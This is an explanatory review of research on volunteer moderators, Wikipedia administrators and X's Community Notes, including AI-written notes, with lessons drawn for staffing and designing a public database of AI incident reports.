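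*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the two main reasons for quitting in the survey were lack of time and struggles with other moderators. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia administrators, similarly contrasts volunteers who leave over conflict and poor leadership with commercial moderators who suffer from traumatic content. But the University of Michigan School of Information's account of the survey, *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023), lists daily exposure to toxic behaviour as a source of burnout for volunteers too, and compares their distress to that of people who answer crisis hotlines.

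Lack of time was also the most common difficulty among the teenage Discord moderators in *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025). They struggled to balance moderation with the rest of their lives, and many expected to stop when they went to college or found a full-time job. These teenagers were probably among the best supported on Discord, so support alone may not solve the problem. In a survey described in *The Moderator Experience*, one in five volunteer moderators on independently run social networks reported burnout.

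The survey of people who quit cannot establish that conflict made them leave. Exhausted people may argue more with colleagues or judge a team leader more harshly. Too many reports could also cause both the arguments and the lack of time, in which case mediation would not address the underlying problem. People who have quit may also remember their last quarrel better than the months of tiredness before it.

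A survey of former moderators also lacks a comparison with those who stayed. Suppose 60% of those who quit had struggled with colleagues. That would suggest conflict drives people away if only 20% of those who stayed had struggled too, but not if 60% had. Researchers could learn more by following new moderators from their first week, or by offering mediation to a random half of teams and comparing how many people leave. Teams can also run short of moderators because too few people join, which a survey of former moderators would not reveal.

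*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) finds only a few very recent studies of reviewers' well-being and little agreement among researchers on what to measure. This makes it hard to say whether burnout is more common on Reddit than elsewhere.

Earlier research on the moderator's role may help explain why relationships matter so much. *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (Matias, 2019) drew on a sample of more than 52,000 subreddits and over a dozen interviews. Other scholars had viewed moderation as free labour for a company, as participation in a community, or as rule by a small group. Matias called it civic labour, and argued that moderators have to manage their position with the platform, their community and other moderators at the same time. Moderators have sometimes used this position to pressure the company, for example by making popular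 subreddits private in protest.

People who review AI incident reports for a public database would be in a similar position, dealing with those who report failures, fellow reviewers, and the organisation that runs the database. The research on moderators suggests that, to stay, reviewers would need limits on their hours and someone outside the team to settle disputes, in addition to better software. This is an inference from a survey of people who moderated conversations, and reviewing AI reports may involve less abuse or fewer quarrels.

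### A longer form for banned users

One way to save moderators time is to make users do more of the work. People banned from a subreddit can appeal by replying to the ban notice. They may write only a sentence, but a moderator might search their history and exchange several messages with them before deciding. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with moderators to design a tool that shifts some of this effort to the user.

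With AppealMod, a bot answers each appeal with a link to a form. The user has to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the broken rule in their own words, explain what led them to break it, and say what they would do differently. They also choose which of five sample comments the subreddit should allow. The appeal stays hidden from moderators until the user completes the form, and then a moderator decides whether to lift the ban.

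The researchers tested the tool for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a photo-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members. When people appealed, the researchers randomly assigned them to the usual process or the form. The median time to complete the form was just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
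| Toxic appeals submitted | 58 | 57 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

In the group with the form, moderators saw only 30% of the appeals, and fewer than 10% of those that an automated classifier had rated as toxic. They still granted almost as many appeals as in the group without the form. They found the answers useful and asked the researchers to apply the tool to every appeal.

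People whose appeals appeared less likely to succeed were also less likely to complete the form. Atreja and colleagues trained a model on thousands of earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. In the experiment, a rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of success was associated with 40% higher odds of completing the form.

But the experiment does not rule out that the form prevented some successful appeals. The difference between 48 and 42 was not statistically significant, but the numbers are small, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% fewer successful appeals to almost 30% more. The form may also have helped some people make a better case while discouraging others who would have succeeded under the usual process, and these effects could offset each other in the totals.

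The classifier rated 259 of the 311 appeals that users abandoned as not toxic. Some of these probably came from spammers or people who didn't care much about the ban, but the researchers did not collect information about who dropped out. They warn that the English-language form may have been harder for people with another first language, and that moderation measures can disproportionately harm marginalised users.

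Whether the form made moderators more responsive depends on which users are counted. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw after users had completed the form, compared with 60% under the usual process. But with the form, they answered only 24% of everyone who appealed, because the others heard only from the bot. A reporting system that published only the first figure would seem more responsive, even though fewer people had received an answer from a human.

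### Would a longer form work for AI reports?

A public database with a growing backlog might want to copy AppealMod. Suppose the imagined database added a long form and lost 70% of its 90 weekly reports, as r/pics did with its appeals. The remaining 27 would take nine hours to review, and the five volunteers have 20 hours between them, so the backlog would begin to shrink immediately.

The database might lose some of its most important reports this way. Suppose ten of the 90 reports described serious failures, and their senders completed the form about a third of the time, as senders of non-toxic appeals did. Reviewers would then see only about three of the ten. They might see more if people with serious reports are more determined, but there are reasons to think friction would work less well here than it did for appeals.

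First, banned users regain access if their appeal succeeds, whereas someone who reports an AI failure often gains little, like the doctor with the faulty scribe. If a longer form doubled the burden of reporting for the 200 doctors in the volunteer's dilemma, from a fifth of the benefit to two fifths, the average number of reports would fall from 1.6 to 0.9, and the chance that nobody reported would rise from almost 20% to almost 40%.

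People who report AI failures may also be unable to answer some of a form's questions. When Atreja and colleagues piloted their form, 11 of the 34 people who completed it said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the reason was normally in the message they received. Someone who used a chatbot through another company's website may have no way to find out which model it was, while an experienced tester could fill in the same form in minutes. A long form could therefore favour reports from experts over those from the people who were harmed.

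Those people may also find the form painful to complete. Someone whose relative developed delusions while using a chatbot might manage a few sentences but not a detailed timeline. AppealMod asked people to reflect on what they had done wrong, and similar questions could make harmed people feel blamed.

Friction works best against people who are abusive or not serious, because they are unlikely to spend five minutes on a form. But many poor AI reports probably come from sincere people who misunderstood what happened, and they may be willing to answer every question. The form would give reviewers more information about these reports but would not necessarily reduce their number.

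The database could get some of the same benefits by accepting a short description first, confirming that it had arrived, and then asking for the model, the date and a copy of the conversation. Reports with full answers could go to the front of the queue, while incomplete ones would stay visible to reviewers, unlike in AppealMod. This would save less time, because someone would still have to check the incomplete reports for signs of serious harm. If that took too long, volunteers could read a random 20 each month to find out what the database was missing.

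## Why large Wikipedias are short of administrators

A moderation team can shrink because members leave after burnout or quarrels, or because too few new people join. Wikipedia is a good place to compare these two causes because its public logs record when a volunteer gains or loses administrator rights. Each language edition also has its own volunteers and rules, so researchers can compare hundreds of communities that do similar work.

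### What administrators do and how editors choose them

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or revert (undo) someone else's edit. Administrators are volunteer editors who can also delete pages, restrict who may edit a page and block disruptive users. Other editors can keep reverting a vandal's edits, but they usually need an administrator to block the account.

Editors traditionally become administrators through a request for adminship. Other editors question and discuss the candidate on a public page and declare their support or opposition. Candidates typically need about two-thirds support, though the rules vary by language. English Wikipedia allows seven days for a request and requires 65–75% support, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page. Since a trial in October 2024, candidates there have also been able to stand in secret-ballot elections, which take place every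 five months and require 70% support.

Some editions appoint administrators indefinitely, while others require them to seek reappointment after a fixed term. Administrators can resign, and many editions remove the rights of those who become inactive. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024), a column in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, describes a new recall procedure on English Wikipedia that can force an administrator to go through selection again.

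### Steady departures and too few recruits

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, which analysed logs from 284 language editions covering January 2018 to June 2025. The paper counted administrators as active in any month when they took at least one administrative action.

The number of active administrators rose on 51% of the editions and stayed the same on another 33%. But it fell on 14 of the 21 editions with the most active administrators (at least 20 a month). These 14 included the French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish editions, and English Wikipedia lost the most.

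Annual departures of administrators from the 14 editions were steady, with few spikes, but in 10 of the editions new administrators were consistently fewer than those leaving.

If an edition has 100 administrators and eight leave every year, it needs eight replacements a year to stay at 100. If it appoints only three a year, it will have 75 after five years, even though the number leaving each year hasn't risen. The edition could close the gap by recruiting five more people a year or by persuading five of the eight to stay. The researchers favour recruitment, partly because communities can do little about some common reasons for leaving, such as life changes that take up people's free time.

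Having fewer administrators is a problem only if their work does not shrink too. On English Wikipedia, logged administrative actions doubled from an average of about 103,000 a month in 2018 to 210,000 in 2024, although bots may account for some of the increase. On French Wikipedia, they fell by 11%. The researchers did not estimate how many administrators an edition needs, so the decline in administrators does not prove that all 14 editions have too few.

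### How far burnout explains the shortage

Earlier research on volunteer moderation has tended to treat burnout and departures as the main risks, and the survey of Facebook and Reddit moderators who had quit fits that view. In late 2024, Wikimedia Foundation researchers instead surveyed current administrators. They invited all 1,285 administrators of the English, French, Indonesian, Polish, Russian and Spanish Wikipedias, and 805 answered at least some of the questions.

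Of these administrators, 86.9% said they rarely or never thought about quitting, and about three quarters expected to still be administrators in two years. Yet 95.8% had experienced conflict in the role, and 68.7% reported abuse or harassment.

Conflict is so common among administrators who stay that it cannot by itself explain why others leave. How severe the conflict was, or whether anyone helped, may matter more. Half of the administrators said more support in conflicts was an essential priority.

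The survey probably understates distress, because it did not include administrators who had already burned out and resigned. Unhappy administrators may also have been less willing to answer. The researchers interviewed five current and seven former administrators, and the former ones mentioned lack of time, conflict and burnout. One from French Wikipedia had felt for months that they were not doing enough and that staying would be irresponsible. But the researchers recruited only former administrators who still had some connection with Wikipedia, and did not contact anyone who had left on bad terms.

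The departure logs do not share this weakness, because they include everyone who lost their rights, whether or not that person would have answered a survey. But when exhausted administrators stop working and keep their rights, the number of active administrators falls and the logs show no departure unless they later resign or are removed for inactivity. These administrators may partly explain the decline in the four shrinking editions where recruitment did not consistently fall short.

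The logs also do not show why people left. Burnout could have caused a similar number of departures every year, and preventing it would then still help. The evidence against burnout shows only that a surge in departures did not cause the decline, so a large Wikipedia could look after its current administrators well and still run short.

### Why qualified editors do not apply

Most of the six editions had plenty of people who met the formal requirements. English Wikipedia had 4,884 eligible editors who had not applied, compared with 838 administrators, and Spanish Wikipedia had 13,694 compared with 56. Indonesian Wikipedia was the exception, with 24 eligible editors and 47 administrators. Of the 6,915 eligible editors invited to take a survey across the six editions, 2,244 responded.

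Many editors knew little about how administrators are selected. On Spanish Wikipedia, 79.1% were only slightly or not at all familiar with the process, compared with 38.3% on English Wikipedia. On English Wikipedia, 62.7% had little or no interest in becoming an administrator. Across all six editions, the most common reasons for lack of interest were a preference for editing (66.2%), the time the work takes (54.7%) and concern about conflict with other editors (34.7%).

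Even so, English Wikipedia had many interested people compared with the number it needed. Even if nobody who ignored the survey was interested, the remaining 37.3% of respondents would correspond to roughly 860 editors, which is more than the current number of administrators.

Few editors who were uninterested in becoming administrators blamed the selection process. But their answers don't measure how many willing people the process deters, because an editor who wants the job but dreads the public vote would not be among the uninterested. Current administrators, who had all got through the process, were more critical of it. Of these, 52.5% thought it was too difficult to become an administrator, and only 7.6% too easy. A former administrator of English Wikipedia called their own request for the role "the worst week of my life".

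Unwritten requirements caused more difficulty than written ones. The written rules vary widely between editions. Some require an account to be two years old, while others set no minimum age. But 69.4% of current administrators said the written requirements had been not very difficult to meet, while 51.5% said the unwritten ones had been somewhat or very difficult. On the English and Indonesian editions, for example, interviewees said that candidates needed an existing administrator to sponsor them and that voters sometimes held self-nomination against candidates.

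Wikipedia's RFA by month page shows how rarely people now apply on English Wikipedia. The figures for 2024 and 2025 include the new elections.

| Year | Candidacies | New administrators |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 920 | 408 |
| 2012 | 92 | 28 |
| 2021 | 11 | 7 |
| 2023 | 19 | 12 |
| 2024 | 53 | 24 |
| 2025 | 32 | 21 |

Candidates in 2021 succeeded more often than those in 2007 (64% versus 44%), so appointments fell because fewer people applied. The two rates are not quite comparable, because administrators later began deleting some hopeless requests that would otherwise have counted as failures.

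The secret ballot offers some evidence that the traditional process had put people off. The trial election attracted 38 candidates, twice as many as had applied in the whole of 2023, and voters elected 11 of them. But only 17 candidates stood in July 2025 and eight in December. The trial may have attracted people who had been waiting for an easier route, and it is unclear how many more will stand each year. The elections also changed other things, such as the timing and the chance to stand alongside others, so secrecy may not have been the main attraction.

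Editors have also tried to make the discussions less unpleasant. Under the 2024 reforms, administrators can volunteer to monitor civility during requests for adminship. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that by August 2026 editors had agreed to let election monitors deal with "blatantly inappropriate" questions as well as personal attacks.

### How tools against vandalism affected newcomers

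Administrators start as new editors, and Wikipedia began losing more new editors in the mid-2000s. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether the methods editors had adopted to control vandalism were partly responsible.

To separate good newcomers from vandals, the researchers first took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and asked volunteers to judge each one's first editing session without knowing when it took place. Newcomers counted as desirable if they contributed something valuable or at least appeared to be trying. The share of desirable newcomers changed little after early 2006, so the later losses did not come from a fall in newcomers' quality.

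Other editors began reverting desirable newcomers more often. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Reverts can explain only part of that fall. If every desirable newcomer who was reverted in 2007 had left, and the others had stayed at the 2006 rate of 25.6%, the overall share who stayed would have been 20.9%, still far above 11.7%. Halfaker and colleagues found that newcomers were also more likely to leave when someone deleted their work, and that retention worsened over time for reasons their model did not capture. They suggest that increasingly complex rules played a part.

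The method of reverting also seemed to matter. Some editors used automated tools such as Huggle, which shows a queue of suspicious edits and lets the editor revert each one with a click. Among desirable newcomers who were reverted, those reverted with an automated tool had lower odds of staying than the rest. The estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3% to 99% lower odds. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, being reverted with a tool was associated with a further reduction in the odds of about half, but this sample included vandals.

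Wikipedia's custom is to discuss a disputed edit on the article's talk page, but when newcomers started a discussion there after a revert, only 7% of Huggle users replied within a week. The reply rate was 53% for users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the normal Wikipedia page, and 56% in 2010 for people who reverted edits by hand. Huggle users may have dealt with more obvious vandalism, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Bots never replied, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted their edits.

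Most of these newcomers would never have wanted to be administrators. English Wikipedia still has thousands of eligible editors, and the loss of newcomers does not explain why so few of them apply. But a smaller or younger project with few eligible editors would be affected sooner by losing newcomers.

### What happened when a bot stopped working

Removing the automation would have had a drawback too. By mid-2012, a bot called ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. If each revert took a person half a minute, the same work would take more than 330 hours a month.

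ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, each time for several days to several weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns to study how well Wikipedia managed without the bot. Reverting an edit took almost twice as long. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught up.

Volunteers and other tools could therefore do the bot's work, but not as quickly. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013) explains that bots made most of their reverts within a minute of the edit, and that no other tool did the same early work. The breakdowns were not a controlled experiment, and other editors might have become exhausted if the bot had stayed offline for a year.

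Fast automation also leaves the harder cases. A study published in The Signpost (2009) found that half of all vandalism on English Wikipedia lasted no more than four minutes, while some subtle vandalism survived for months or years.

### Recruiting editors for AI incidents

A public database of AI incidents needs editors who review reports and turn them into reliable entries. Nobody has tested whether the findings from Wikipedia apply to these editors, but the studies suggest that a database should plan how to recruit editors before its current ones start to leave.

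The database could recruit people who have already submitted good reports. It could invite them to try a small task, such as spotting duplicate reports, and later let them check sources or draft entries under supervision. As a similar intermediate step, Portuguese Wikipedia lets trusted editors who are not administrators block new accounts for up to 24 hours for vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation's researchers recommend this kind of gradual path, along with mentoring, but did not test whether either produces more administrators. A gradual path may work less well for AI incidents, because many people report only the one failure that affected them. A doctor who reports a faulty AI scribe might have useful medical knowledge but not want to review reports about chatbots.

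The requirements should also be public and specific. The people running a database might ask for five accepted reports, a declaration of any links to AI companies, and a trial review of ten old cases. Applicants could then see whether they qualify without knowing an existing editor. The organisers would still need to use some judgement, because incident editors may see private medical details or accusations against named people, but they could explain how they judge candidates and discuss each one in private.

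Automated screening could undermine this recruitment if it discourages first-time reporters. Suppose 200 people a year send a first report in good faith, and one in 20 of those who stay involved eventually becomes an editor. The database would gain two or three editors a year if newcomers stayed at Wikipedia's early 2006 rate of 25.6%, but only about one at the 2007 rate of 11.7%. If two editors left every year, the team would slowly grow at the 2006 rate and shrink at the 2007 rate. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and people who report AI failures may behave differently from new Wikipedia editors.

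The database could avoid this and still use automation. Software could find likely duplicates and move urgent reports to the front, while a person handles rejections of first-time reporters. The rejection message could explain what was missing and name someone who will answer questions. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues) describes a similar Wikipedia project, the Teahouse, which offers new editors support and helps them get to know the community. The database could test this approach by sending a random half of rejected first-time reporters a personal reply and the other half a standard message, then comparing how many in each group report again within six months.

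## Community Notes contributors whose work is rarely shown

X (formerly Twitter) uses Community Notes to add corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's work, and an algorithm combines the ratings to select the notes that everyone on X can see. Most volunteers never get a verdict, whereas a new Wikipedia editor whose edit is reverted at least knows that a person or bot has looked at it. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm's code, so researchers can also study the notes that stayed hidden.

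### From a draft to a public note

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), their Rating Impact score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can write notes only once the score reaches a minimum. Writers lose the right to submit new notes if at least three of their last five ended up as "Not Helpful". X wants to favour contributors with a record of accuracy, but these rules may also push people to rate the way they expect the majority to.

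A contributor who finds a misleading post writes a short explanation, normally with links to sources. Other users can request a note, and an alert goes out once a post has five requests. But *Request a Note* (2025) found that contributors tend to write their notes before the fifth request, so the requests probably prompt few notes. Contributors with "top writer" status wrote their notes a median of 7.8 hours after the post appeared, compared with 8.8 hours for other contributors.

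Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until the ratings produce a result, its status is "Needs More Ratings". X displays the note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, according to *Community Notes by X*. It then searches for the values that best predict the ratings people actually gave. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula, which in words is:

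predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint, a number, from past ratings without being told who is left-wing or right-wing, so that people who tend to agree get similar numbers. A note's viewpoint is positive if people with positive viewpoints like it more than others do.

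The note intercept is the part of a note's appeal that the other terms can't account for. X displays a note if its intercept reaches 0.40. The November 2026 revision of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) still used this threshold. Since March 2025, a note has also needed at least ten ratings from users with different points of view.

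A small invented example shows how a popular note can stay hidden. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has an intercept of 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Note A gets 90 ratings from people at +1, who all call it helpful, and ten from people at −1, who all call it unhelpful. To predict these ratings exactly, the algorithm needs:

0.2 + note intercept + note viewpoint = 1

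0.2 + note intercept − note viewpoint = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2 × note intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3 and the viewpoint is 0.5. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the praise, so the note misses the threshold even though 90% of raters liked it.

| | Helpful ratings at +1 | Helpful ratings at −1 | Overall approval | Note viewpoint | Note intercept | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
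| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Note C | 100 of 100 | no raters | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

Note B has a lower approval rate, but both sides like it equally, so all of its appeal goes into the intercept. Note C has unanimous praise from one side and no ratings from the other. Its ratings show only that the intercept and viewpoint add up to 0.8, which is true of many pairs of numbers. The algorithm picks the pair with the smallest total penalty for large values, and the penalty is five times heavier for intercepts (0.15) than for viewpoints (0.03). In that pair, the viewpoint is five times the intercept, so the intercept is only 0.13.

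The real algorithm estimates the values for all raters and notes together, and X applies further filters. The design makes it hard for one political camp to push through its own notes, but it also lets a camp block a correct note by consistently rejecting it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports simulations in which a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

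### Why most notes stay hidden

More than 90% of notes are never shown to the public. Chopra (2025) reported this figure in *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published*, from a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) of all 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025. The notes were in 55 languages, according to DDIA's *A Deep Dive Into X’s Community Notes*. The news publication Indicator found that the published share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

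Raters rejected very few of the notes that X did not display. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, covers notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of the 392,451 notes by human contributors, and raters rejected 4.1%. Another 79.5% still had the status "Needs More Ratings", and the rest were too new to have a status.

X's rules bar the public from seeing some of these notes. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is *not* misleading, but only other raters can read it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found 2,981 such notes on a sample of posts whose accuracy users had questioned. In Purnell's data, such notes make up 17.6% of human notes. Excluding them raises the share of human notes on display from 8.9% to about 10.9%. These notes may still be useful, because they can persuade raters that a post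 needs no correction.

Purnell mainly blames a shortage of raters for the notes that are still waiting, but some of the study's own figures suggest that disagreement matters more. Of the 22,499 waiting notes written by AI systems, only 7,040 had too few ratings. A filter had blocked the rest, about 69%, because their early ratings were sharply polarised, and more ratings from the same side would not have helped. The study has no such breakdown for human notes, but they averaged 81 ratings each, compared with 55 for AI notes. Many human notes could still have had very few ratings.

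Contributors have the most trouble agreeing on political notes. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* reports that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes they see, but contributors often struggle to agree on charged topics. ISD examined notes on some 27,000 posts, and about half of those notes were on lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle.

Volunteers also wrote fewer notes in 2025. NBC News counted nearly 120,000 in January and fewer than 60,000 in May, while visits to X fell by only about 6%. The decline seems to have levelled off later that year, since Purnell's monthly figures for human notes range from about 54,000 to 70,000.

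### Notes that disappear after display

A note that reaches the threshold can still disappear later, because the algorithm recalculates its score as new ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, but 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their status and disappeared. Only 7% of all the notes were displayed and stayed visible.

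Ratings increased sharply once a note became visible. People with views similar to the writer's gave it more support, and people with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores under alternative assumptions, these negative ratings appeared to contribute substantially to notes disappearing. Notes about health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

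The comparison of ratings shortly before and after display is fairly good evidence that display changes how people rate a note. But X didn't display notes at random, and a note may appear just as its post starts spreading to a more hostile audience. Some disappearances may also have been justified, if the larger audience spotted a mistake. The data end in mid-2024, before X began requiring ten ratings from people with different views, so the current rate may be different.

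### Does publication keep people writing?

Many contributors leave quickly. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of those who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still active one year later, and 29% two years later. Indicator reported that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. The programme depends heavily on the people who stay. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote 32% of all the notes that raters found helpful.

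The low publication rate may discourage contributors, since some people who flag posts give up after hearing nothing. But contributors whose notes are published might also write more because they are more skilled or committed. To separate these explanations, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared contributors whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The notes in both groups should be about equally good, so a jump in later activity at the threshold would suggest that publication itself made the difference.

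The first version of their paper, in October 2025, studied 5,999 contributors whose first note scored within 0.05 of the threshold for publication. Publication appeared to raise the chance of writing another note by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.1). Indicator reported this as "5%", which could be mistaken for a relative increase.

The revised version no longer finds a statistically significant effect. Scores go up and down, so a note's final score doesn't reliably show whether X ever displayed it. The researchers switched to a method that allows for this and left out notes within 0.01 of the threshold. The new estimate is larger, at 9.6 percentage points, but its interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5. About 69.2% of authors just below the threshold wrote again. An increase of 9.6 points would mean publication made them about 14% more likely to do so, but the data are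 equally compatible with no effect.

Even a precise estimate would cover only authors who came close to publication. Readers could infer little from it about someone whose note got three ratings and stayed in the queue for months. It also couldn't show whether a run of unpublished notes discourages people, because the researchers studied only the first one.

In May 2025, an outage briefly removed notes from X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. There was no comparison group, and the drop could have several causes. Some people may have stopped because their work was invisible, and others because seeing notes normally reminded them to contribute. The fault could also have prevented some of them from contributing at all. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that those who carried on may not have noticed that the notes had gone.

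People have other reasons to contribute. Indicator mentions research suggesting that many contributors want to correct their political opponents, while several of the most active told Mantzarlis that they wanted to make the internet slightly better. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) notes that all the systems it examined rely on volunteers to some extent, and discusses public recognition as one way platforms could reward them.

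### AI note writers

In July 2025, X invited developers to build AI systems that write notes, and the first of these notes appeared in September. People rate the AI-written notes under the same rules as any other note. The AI systems cannot rate notes, so they add to the raters' workload.

Purnell's study covers the first seven months, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes (7.4% of the total) and did better than people on most measures.

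| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Still needing more ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Included at least one link | 87.8% | 100% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 908 | 304 |

If each rating takes 1.5 minutes, volunteers spent almost 23 hours on ratings for each human-written note that X displayed, and under eight hours for each AI-written one. These figures include time spent on notes that X did not display.

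The comparison favours the AI systems because they could write notes only on posts they considered misleading, while the human totals include "not misleading" notes, which X never displays. Without those notes, the gap in display rates narrows to 18.0% for AI versus 10.9% for people. The same problem affects Purnell's main measure of quality, the percentage of notes rated helpful among those with a final verdict (88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people). A "not misleading" note can receive the status "Not Helpful" but never "Helpful", so it can only lower the human score.

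The journalism magazine CJR, by contrast, found AI notes neither obviously better nor worse than human ones, with quality depending heavily on how each developer designed the system. Ratings in Purnell's data also varied by account. Raters found at least 86% of the judged notes helpful for each of the seven busiest AI writers, but only 32% and 46% for the two weakest.

AI writers had more trouble recognising when a post needed no correction. One correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times. This would have taken about 6,900 hours, which they could have spent rating notes written by people.

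The number of human notes stayed fairly steady as AI output grew, so Purnell concludes that AI systems added to human work and did not appear to displace it. The evidence is a correlation, and human contributions might have recovered from their 2025 fall without the AI systems. But the systems can't have caused the fall, which began months before their first note.

Their share of visible notes has since grown quickly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator's tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 58.8% on 5 May, including notes that an AI system started and people refined. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes showed that people valued them.

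The share of notes written by AI can rise even if human output stays the same, so a rising share doesn't prove that AI systems are driving people away. However, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the number of published human notes remains far below its earlier peaks. AI notes may contribute to this by taking up time that raters could have spent on human notes. Nobody has tested whether this discourages human writers.

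The programme now also depends on very few operators. If the developers of those eight accounts lost interest, or X changed the terms of access, the programme could lose about half of its future visible notes. Reddit teams that rely on one or two moderators face a similar risk, but they lose only one person's work when a moderator leaves. Several AI writers could fail together if they use the same underlying model.

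### Did Grok draw volunteers away?

X users can also ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check a post by tagging Grok in a reply. It normally answers within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed a note on 3.3% of them. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, but only 30.4% of its answers included a named source or a link, compared with nearly nine in ten human notes in Purnell's data.

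Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes the main evidence that Grok displaced volunteers, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. Zhou and Hou used the three months before the chatbot's introduction to project what participation would have been without it. In the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection.

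This supports a causal claim only if the projection was realistic. Three months is a short period to base a trend on, and these three were unusual. Indicator dates Grok's integration into X to about March 2025, but NBC News reports that submissions had already peaked in January and started falling in February. If the three months after the launch began in March, they also include the May outage, when participation fell for a different reason.

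In a second working paper, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand also found a substantial drop in new notes after the Grok chatbot arrived. They suggest that such systems may be a substitute for Community Notes, but say their data do not provide evidence of a causal effect. Grok might have contributed to a decline that was already under way, but no study has shown how much.

The small overlap between Grok requests and notes has two possible explanations. 84.4% of the posts that users asked Grok about had no note, so Grok may mostly serve people whom volunteers would never have reached. Or some of those people might have written or requested a note if Grok hadn't already answered them. At busy times, X now lets only paying subscribers get replies from Grok, so researchers could check whether other users request more notes then. They would need to account for the news events that make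 those times busy.

### What agreement could settle about AI incidents

Nobody has tested a scoring system like this on AI incidents, but it could help when people disagree about how serious an incident is. For example, supporters and opponents of abortion rights might disagree about whether a chatbot's slanted answer about abortion did harm. If people from both groups rated the incident as serious, the people running a database could be more confident that neither group had exaggerated the harm. The same approach might limit the influence of a company's fans or of campaigners against it.

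Agreement can't establish what happened inside an AI system. A hundred people with varied opinions could all blame the training data when the real cause was a faulty software update. If an AI medical scribe drafts the wrong dose, a reviewer needs to compare the draft with a recording of the appointment or the doctor's correction. A true report could also fail as Note A did, if people who trust the product reject it regardless of the evidence.

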